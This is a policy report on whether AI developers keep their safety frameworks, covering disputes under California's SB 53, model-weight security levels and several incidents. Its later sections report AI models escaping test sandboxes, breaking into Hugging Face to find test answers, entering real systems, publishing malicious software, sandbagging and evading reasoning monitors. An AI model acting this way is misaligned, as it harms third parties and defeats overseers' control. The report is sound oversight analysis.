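The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. A spokesperson said the model had completed the company's full testing process and shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed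 this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Weighing the two readings

The text gives OpenAI's reading some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk in the column beside it. The only risk in that column involving a misaligned model also mentions long-range autonomy. A model that cannot act for long on its own hardly poses the danger that the safeguard is meant to prevent.

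But neither the threshold column nor the safeguards column mentions autonomy. The safeguards column does include other conditions, since misuse safeguards are for external deployment and misalignment safeguards are for large-scale internal deployment. This suggests that an autonomy condition would also appear there if one were intended. A second table in the framework supports the same reading. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is "High" or "Critical" in any of the tracked categories. The cybersecurity clause would add very little to that general rule if it also required autonomy.

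At least one outside reader had interpreted the clause in the stricter way before any release depended on it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the requirements that "High" cyber capability triggers. The post adds the word "probably", so the clause may not have been entirely clear even then.

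The appendix that the clause cites narrows the disagreement a good deal. In it, OpenAI lists claims that can establish that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. The first is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, and the suggested evidence is an evaluation of long-range autonomy. A model that lacks autonomy would therefore pass on either reading, but the strict reading requires OpenAI to demonstrate this lack before large-scale internal use, while OpenAI's own reading requires no demonstration until autonomy appears.

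In February 2026, OpenAI did not know how autonomous its model was. It wrote in the system card that it lacked robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Whether the model needed safeguards therefore depended on who bore the burden of proof. OpenAI was much less cautious about autonomy than about cyber capability. It applied cyber safeguards because it could not rule out "High" capability, but did without safeguards for autonomy because it had no evidence of the ability.

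The other evidence in the system card is mixed:

- OpenAI wrote that the network simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one of them the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file, and used it to delete the alerts.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis.
- Irregular, a security company, gave the model a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them.
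- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. These were short tasks in which the testers told the model to sabotage another one. Apollo found low but non-zero rates of covert behaviour.

This evidence leaves open whether the model could run a whole cyberattack without human direction. The Midas Project also pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

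The Midas Project has the better case on the wording alone. OpenAI may well be telling the truth about what it meant, but readers could not have known that from the clause, and the company explained it only in the card released with the model. If OpenAI had corrected the framework a month earlier, there would have been no breach to allege, and outsiders could have debated whether the narrower rule was wise.

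Even a stricter clause might have bound OpenAI less than it would seem to. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions OpenAI's framework requires and which it only encourages or allows. They concluded, as their title puts it, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. That is a strong conclusion, but parts of the framework support it. The safeguards are "guidelines", the examples in the appendix are not a "definitive checklist", and the chief executive or a delegate makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

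OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card describes the first general-purpose model to which the company applied its "High" cybersecurity safeguards.

### Deep Think and the meaning of "material"

Google's case depends on whether an update was large enough to require new tests. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

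The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had run further safety evaluations, and that these had shown it could safely release the model. Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

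A rise of more than 50 percentage points is hard to call immaterial, but ARC-AGI-2 does not measure whether a model can help to build a weapon or attack a network. A model's score on symbolic puzzles may rise with little change in those abilities. Some of the gap may also come from comparing a special mode with a standard model. This uncertainty is a reason to run the tests, as the clause requires.

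If the second reply is accurate, Google did run the extra tests. The clause as Gallagher quotes it requires evaluations but does not mention publishing them, so Google may have kept its promise in a way outsiders cannot confirm. But the two replies are somewhat hard to reconcile, because a company that thought its old tests were enough had little need to run more. The suspicion about the underlying model is based on timing. Google could resolve it by stating which model Deep Think ran on between 12 and 19 February and publishing the date and results of the extra tests.

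### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's framework contains a number, which leaves less room for argument. According to Gallagher, the version of August 2025 rules out deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%, almost 22 percentage points above the limit.

xAI's justification was that the model was for coding, so the threshold did not apply to it. There is something to this, because a tool that mostly completes lines of code has fewer occasions to deceive anyone than a chatbot giving advice. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer with limited supervision. That seems right for a coding agent with access to a company's systems. A false report that its tests had passed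 could do more damage there than a lie in conversation.

Gallagher classifies this case as ignoring the rules, although xAI, like OpenAI, offered an interpretation of its rule. OpenAI's interpretation had more support in the text, since OpenAI could point to the words "in conjunction with" in the same row of its table. Gallagher mentions no exception for coding models in xAI's framework, and if there was none, xAI added one after the result was known. The framework's loose "may utilize" wording might give xAI a better defence, but only if the company admits that the limit was never firm.

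xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with what Gallagher calls an "honesty rate" of 49%, "just below the threshold". The second phrase makes sense only if 49% is the share of lies, in which case the model passed by a single point. A margin that thin means little statistically. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily move a result near 50% by three points in either direction. Nor is 50% a demanding standard, since a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would meet it.

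### The missing risk tiers for Astra

The Midas Project's next complaint against OpenAI was about an assessment the company hadn't published. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, its framework under SB 53, covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI describes three tiers of rising danger for each risk except manipulation.

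*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the major models it released after May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance, and told Fortune that the newer document explains how its existing safety practices align with regulatory requirements.

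The clause requires less than the complaint suggests. OpenAI promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when it launches a model. It does not expressly promise to publish a tier, and it says it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". So a system card without a tier number is not a clear breach if OpenAI has published the details of its assessments somewhere.

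For cyber offence, the missing number makes almost no difference because readers can work out the tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the framework's description of Tier 3 repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of "Critical" nearly word for word.

Loss of control is different because, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no matching category. A Tier 2 model is about as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its written reasoning. In the Astra card, OpenAI reported that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when pushed to do so, and could "sometimes evade our internal monitors" when asked to carry out sabotage. It is unclear whether "sometimes" is enough to count as "reliably". OpenAI published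 much of the evidence a reader would need to judge this, but apparently not its own conclusion, which readers needed more for this risk than for the others. It may have left the conclusion out because it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

Astra also raised a question under the older framework, in which OpenAI says that if a model reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity, it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a "Critical" standard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that level for Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. The requirements included isolated test environments, encryption, and monitors that can prompt staff to interrupt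 dangerous activity.

A partial pause falls short of the halt the clause requires, unless OpenAI had already specified the required standard. The company could argue that the new controls were that standard, and the clause does not say it must publish one. But the announcement does not mention a "Critical" standard, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI met the condition for continuing or again read the clause loosely. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level.

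Astra's safeguards for internal use were much stronger than those for GPT-5.3-Codex. Monitoring now alerted people who could stop the model's work, and Astra had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff could use it widely. OpenAI wrote that the framework required internal safeguards because of Astra's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously", which matches the interpretation of the framework it had announced in February.

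In July, experimental OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the incident, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. In the Astra card, OpenAI said that it had tightened its controls on training and testing after the incident. The disputed clause was about models that get around the company's own controls, as these did. A stricter reading of it in February would have required OpenAI to work on the problem sooner, though there is no evidence that this would have prevented the break-in.

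### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

A company that changes its framework openly does not break it. The companies that made commitments at Seoul kept the right to change their frameworks if they explained why, so the quality of the explanation matters. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened from one version to the next without clear justification. They warn that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. OpenAI has promised to write its interpretation of the misalignment clause into the Preparedness Framework, which will also change the framework's text.

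Anthropic made the most important change so far when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Earlier versions consisted of "if-then" commitments, under which a model that reached a certain capability required a certain safeguard, and Anthropic would pause if it could not provide one.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave one reason for the change. In an account that Gallagher quotes, he said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Tests for dangerous capabilities rarely give a clear yes or no, so someone has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. If a "yes" would stop the company's main work while its competitors carried on, everyone involved has a reason to prefer "no". Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments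 under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave TIME a simpler reason, that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's argument is partly convincing. A company is more likely to report honestly what its models can do when the consequences for it are milder, and honest reports are valuable even if nothing follows automatically. The GPT-5.3-Codex case offers some support, since OpenAI could readily rate its model "High" when the rating did not prevent the release. But removing the pause gives companies less reason to misreport only by making the result matter less, as the same case shows. Once the rating was in place, the dispute moved to what it required, and OpenAI took the less demanding view.

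Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Such a body would face less commercial pressure, though it would need deep access to the model. It would not solve the problem Kaplan raised, that Anthropic would have had to stop while others did not.

Critics had expected the change. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that cut into their returns. Gallagher agrees with much of Kaplan's diagnosis, writing that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, not because its requirements were wrong. But Kaplan sees competition as a reason not to make the promise alone, while Gallagher sees it as a reason to have standards that companies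 do not write for themselves. Both could be right, but a company that drops its promise before any shared rule exists is bound by neither in the meantime.

### A thinner document for the law

Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, it published the Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to comply with the law. Gallagher describes the new framework as significantly thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The policy's more detailed promises are therefore voluntary, and the legally binding promises in the framework leave most decisions to Anthropic.

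Companies have respectable reasons to keep a voluntary policy separate from a compliance document. A company may want its voluntary policy to be ambitious and experimental, and lawyers would remove much of the ambition if every sentence could lead to a penalty. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, thinks it is arguably a strength that the law doesn't prescribe what frameworks contain, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to settle on the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical details, but objects to leaving them to the companies. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance document would probably find that it had complied, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to satisfy.

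OpenAI's two documents differ in a similar way. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the tiers but does not list the safeguards each tier requires. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The framework has no close equivalent to the clause on misalignment safeguards, which was specific enough for outsiders to argue in February that OpenAI had broken it. A company that wanted to avoid such arguments would have good reason to write its legal framework in general terms.

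### Holding back a model

Companies sometimes hold back a model on safety grounds. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Holding back a finished model is costly, so the decision is evidence against the idea that companies always put release ahead of safety once a product is ready. But the explanation includes no score for the bar or for the model, so an outsider could not use it to predict what OpenAI would do with its next model. "If-then" promises, like the ones Anthropic dropped, were meant to make such decisions predictable.

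## How can outsiders tell whether a developer's systems are secure?

A developer that calls its systems secure may mean that its models will not break into other people's systems, that nobody will steal its model weights, or that nobody will turn its products against the people who use them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over the first of these, because the model did not stay within its authorization well enough. Outsiders get different evidence about each of the three.

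### Five levels of security for model weights

A claim that model weights are secure is hard to test until someone specifies the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, therefore defines five security levels by the attacker that each should withstand. RAND interviewed more than thirty experts for the report, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins.

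| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | None set |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | None set |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own disgruntled staff | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which the top states can run more than 100 times a year | 4 |
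| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

Each level includes all the measures of the one below. At SL2 a company encrypts its weights, stores them on servers rather than laptops, and hires outsiders to test its defences. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level. At SL3 even authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

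At SL4, hardware also limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. This slows theft because the weights of a frontier model are so large. Suppose they take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one gigabyte a day (both figures are invented). A thief who controlled all the software would still need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy them. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others saying they would fail to stop thieves while severely hampering legitimate work.

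In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements meant to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are designed for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and they would keep the weights on a network with no outside connections. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but it does not commit either company to adopting it. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

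Two competent auditors with full access could disagree about whether a company has reached SL3 or SL4, so it matters who made the assessment. RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so it does not award levels. Its experts were also divided on what the top levels require. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

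### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 that it encrypts unreleased weights, monitors them continuously, logs access and requires more than one person's approval. The security chapter doesn't include a RAND level and singles out only insiders as a type of attacker. Under the older Preparedness Framework, a "High" capability rating in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarises. Neither document specifies how capable an outside attacker these measures should stop.

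Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) uses RAND's terms, but in a column of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. It says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own. It plans instead to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3, and to fund ambitious security research once a model can automate AI research.

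ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. According to its log of policy changes, Anthropic in May 2025 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop (Anthropic, 2026). Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a reader who confused the two standards would overestimate what Anthropic has promised.

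Google is more specific about which attackers it plans for. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a new "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse. This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a model's security to fall below the recommended level if Google judges it adequate for another reason, such as that it matches the security of similar models. Even an outsider who learned that Google had missed Level 2+ could therefore not show that it had broken its framework.

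Google argues that some safeguards achieve much less if other companies do not adopt them, and Anthropic now makes a similar argument, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The argument holds up to a point for securing model weights, because a thief who wants a model that can help design a pathogen will steal it from the company with the weakest security. Strong security at one company may therefore only redirect the theft. The argument is much weaker for the company with the most capable model, because a thief cannot get an equally capable one elsewhere.

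None of the three companies publishes enough for an outsider to judge its defences, which helps to explain why the average score for securing model weights was 17% in the study of the White House commitments. Anthropic says it must balance openness against protecting sensitive details. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly share some information, but warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could affect far more people than those at the company.

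Anthropic has disclosed some of its security plans. In October 2024 it announced that it would plant fake model weights and watch for anyone who accessed them. Knowing that decoys exist doesn't help a thief recognise one. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they protect their models from theft (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). However, these descriptions are still the companies' own accounts.

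### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 establish

Certificates add to that account because someone outside the company has examined its records. OpenAI cites two common ones, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company has identified its risks and chosen measures to deal with them, and that it keeps both under review. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an accounting firm examines whether the company's controls worked as described over a period, typically between three months and a year. If a company states that two people must approve any access to its weights, the auditor can check a sample of access records for both approvals. OpenAI also lists ISO 27018 and ISO 27701, which deal with personal data, so certificates are relevant to the promise to users too.

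Readers can't learn from either certificate which attackers the company could stop. The company chooses which systems the audit covers and, to a large extent, which controls the auditor checks. An auditor could find that every control works even if a foreign intelligence agency could steal from the company within a month. RAND warns of a similar weakness in flexible security frameworks, under which organisations can have "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. For SL4, it calls for a stricter standard, FedRAMP High, which the US government applies to cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. The public also rarely sees a full SOC 2 report, since companies usually show it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

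OpenAI cited its certificates in May 2026. Two months later, its own models gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. The auditors did not necessarily make a mistake. The controls they checked may have worked as described but failed against an attacker nobody had planned for, or the audit may not have covered the research systems. Readers of any certificate first need to know which systems the audit covered, and OpenAI's framework does not specify this.

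### Copying a model's abilities without its weights

Even if a developer protects its weights perfectly, a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The rival sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without needing to enter the developer's network. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes, and Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets that a company must protect.

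Distillation is hard to prevent because it uses the same outputs the company sells. At SL3, RAND's measures include limiting how many queries one set of credentials can make and blocking suspicious queries. A rival could presumably get around the limit by spreading its queries over many accounts. According to RAND, the main thing its experts agreed on was that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

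Staff can also take the methods behind a model with them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways these methods can leak and proposes a parallel set of five security levels. Some insights are harder to protect than weights, because a researcher can pass them on in a short conversation, while weights are large files that a company can restrict access to. A promise to secure weights therefore covers only one of the ways a competitor or a state could obtain a model's abilities.

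### Testing how companies handle reported flaws

An attacker might hide text in a web page that makes an AI assistant send a user's private files to a stranger. Outsiders find many flaws that allow such attacks, but a company can fix them only if the reports reach someone who will act. By early 2024, many AI companies had told the US or British government that they would accept reports of flaws, and some had said they would offer rewards.

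In February 2024 a researcher tested these promises in a personal capacity. The researcher looked up how each company accepted reports of flaws, sent trial reports to see whether the process worked, and scored each company out of 20. The test covered ordinary software flaws and flaws in the AI models.

| Score out of 20 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 20 | Google, NVIDIA |
| 18 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft |
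| 12 to 16 | Inflection (16), Meta (14), Anthropic (13), Cohere and OpenAI (12 each) |
| 4 to 9 | Salesforce (9), Adobe and Amazon (6 each), IBM and Palantir (5 each), Scale AI (4) |
| 1 | Stability AI |

The median score was 12. A company could have earned 17 points, enough to place in the top five, by listing an email address and answering the messages sent to it. Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the low scores, since these steps are simple and the researcher found every company's press contact within minutes. Companies did much better on ordinary software flaws, for which they had long-established processes, than on flaws in their models.

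This exercise tested how companies behave, whereas the assessments of frameworks and disclosures depend mostly on what companies write. Silence is also easier to interpret here, because a company that promised to take reports and ignores one has broken its promise. But a quick reply to a trial report does not show that the company fixes real flaws, let alone that its product has few of them. The scores are also nearly three years old, so they don't show how the same companies would respond today. Anyone with an email account could repeat the exercise, for instance with the disclosure programmes that OpenAI mentions in its 2026 framework.

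### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Until 2026, the promise about a model's own conduct mostly concerned what might happen in future. In its May framework, OpenAI wrote that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in an isolated computing environment and traffic leaving it is restricted by default. In July several OpenAI models, working on a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, got past those restrictions. They exchanged messages that OpenAI had not authorised, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They obtained some private data there.

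Hugging Face detected the intrusion, began containing it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. The company linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) wrote in that first statement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account published on 26 August, says that an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant.

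Outsiders learned about the missed warnings only because OpenAI decided to publish them. They had some independent evidence about the rest. Fortune (2026) describes a 23-page report by Hugging Face, published alongside a seven-point update from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report in August.

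OpenAI had stronger safeguards than the ones it used in this test. It already ran monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. In a later replica of the test, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calculated both figures knowing what had gone wrong, so they may overstate how well the same safeguards would handle a different failure.

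OpenAI also found a weakness in the test. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. When agents could not succeed by permitted means, they kept trying other means. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken or impossible task and stop.

Its other changes are easier to check, at least in principle. OpenAI now requires reasoning to be monitored in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity. Because this rule has a clear threshold and deadline, an outsider with access to the alert records could check whether staff followed it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds plans for regular automated security tests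 and a centralised response to incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI then asked California to legally require monitoring during development, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary and might also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

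### Four incidents at Anthropic, and others

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July and found three incidents within a day. In each, Claude had entered a real organisation's systems while looking for a hidden piece of data in a fictional exercise. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed Claude's access.

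Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while collecting records for METR to examine. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that it had found no other case as serious.

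Anthropic's earlier promises bear less directly on these incidents than OpenAI's line about egress. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the main danger from misaligned models is sabotage that would make a global catastrophe more likely, and these break-ins were far less serious than that. The company had also been tightening its internal security since April, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

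Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards that belief. It regretted using what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

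The evidence for this came from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it saw. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. When the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. Another model had stopped by itself during its incident, which Anthropic cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism. That model continued its attack in most of the restarted runs, so anyone who relied on the July account would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

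Anthropic briefly paused its cybersecurity evaluations and added a monitor that can block a model's attempt to leave a test environment. It also asked outside partners to check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, and tell the model what it must not do. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if a connection is open by mistake, when "You do not have internet access" would be false. OpenAI has likewise promised to give its outside testers recommended security controls.

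OpenAI found that monitors that read a model's reasoning were very effective at flagging its own incident. But Anthropic found that its new monitors of this kind, which review runs afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitors to treat the situation as not real. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. In simulations based on the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

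In a separate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

### What an incident proves

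A single breach would disprove a claim that a system cannot be breached, but developers rarely make that claim. RAND's definitions contain words such as "likely" and "most", and a company that had promised only SL3 would not have broken its promise if a state's best hackers stole from it. OpenAI said it used sandboxes and restricted egress, and it did, but its models got past them. The incident shows that these measures were insufficient, but it doesn't make OpenAI's statement false. In the same chapter, OpenAI also wrote that its approach "ensures" the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its critical assets while it develops AI. That claim about results is much harder to defend now that its models have reached secret credentials in its research systems, even though OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

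A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that a developer's systems are secure. At the start of July 2026, Anthropic had reported none of its four incidents, although the first had happened in January. The problem is worse with stolen model weights, because copying them leaves the originals in place and the company may never notice. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

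Even careful testing can easily miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried the same risk, a tester who watched 1,000 of them would have about a 4% chance of seeing an incident. But four of the six runs came from a single exercise, so a tester who never tried that exercise would have had an even lower chance.

The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks, so ranking companies by that number would reward those that never searched. More useful measures are how many runs a company examined, by what method, and whether anyone outside the company has seen them. Anthropic has published the first two for its larger search, in which software picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again, which is a good sign.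 But Anthropic had learned that a model's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor, and a Claude reviewer might be misled in the same way. METR's investigation, for which Anthropic agreed to share transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, could show whether it was.

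## How is a claim to act within the law tested?

An AI developer that promises to obey the law takes on no new duty, because statutes on consumer protection, privacy and data security already bind it. The US privacy group EPIC wrote in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "no law has an AI exemption".

A promise to act within the law can still add something if it includes a factual claim about the company's conduct, because that claim can be false. OpenAI made such a claim when it said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. To test it, someone has to establish what the company did and what the law required.

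A company can also set itself a standard where the law is unsettled. In the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to give oversight staff enough power to "ensure models do not hack" technical systems, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. US law has not settled who is responsible when a model breaks into a computer without instructions, so the promise goes beyond what the law clearly requires. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Anthropic was more guarded in its share prospectus, where it warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it is unclear which laws might apply.

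Some developers also write rules for the model's own behaviour. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models "must not engage in illegal activity", whether by producing illegal content or by acting illegally themselves. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes this rule alongside a softer one from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models, under which Claude should prefer the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". In January 2026, Anthropic replaced that constitution with a much longer text that relies more on the model's judgment and treats the rule of law as one of many values to weigh. A single illegal act by a model would break OpenAI's rule but might be consistent with Anthropic's newer text.

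### What a legal record proves

Outsiders mostly learn whether a company has broken the law from lawsuits and regulators, and some of the resulting records are stronger evidence than others. An allegation in a complaint is one side's account that no judge has yet tested. Both sides agree to a settlement because they prefer its terms to continuing the case. The company may pay because it broke the law or because it wants to avoid even a small chance of a much larger loss, and it usually admits nothing.

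A court judgment is good evidence of whether a company obeyed the law because the court has heard both sides, but it decides only one dispute and a higher court can reverse it. A regulator's fine is usually weaker evidence because the same authority investigates and decides, and the company can then challenge the result in court. The absence of judgments against a company is poor evidence that it obeys the law, since it may have settled every case.

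### Training data and fair use

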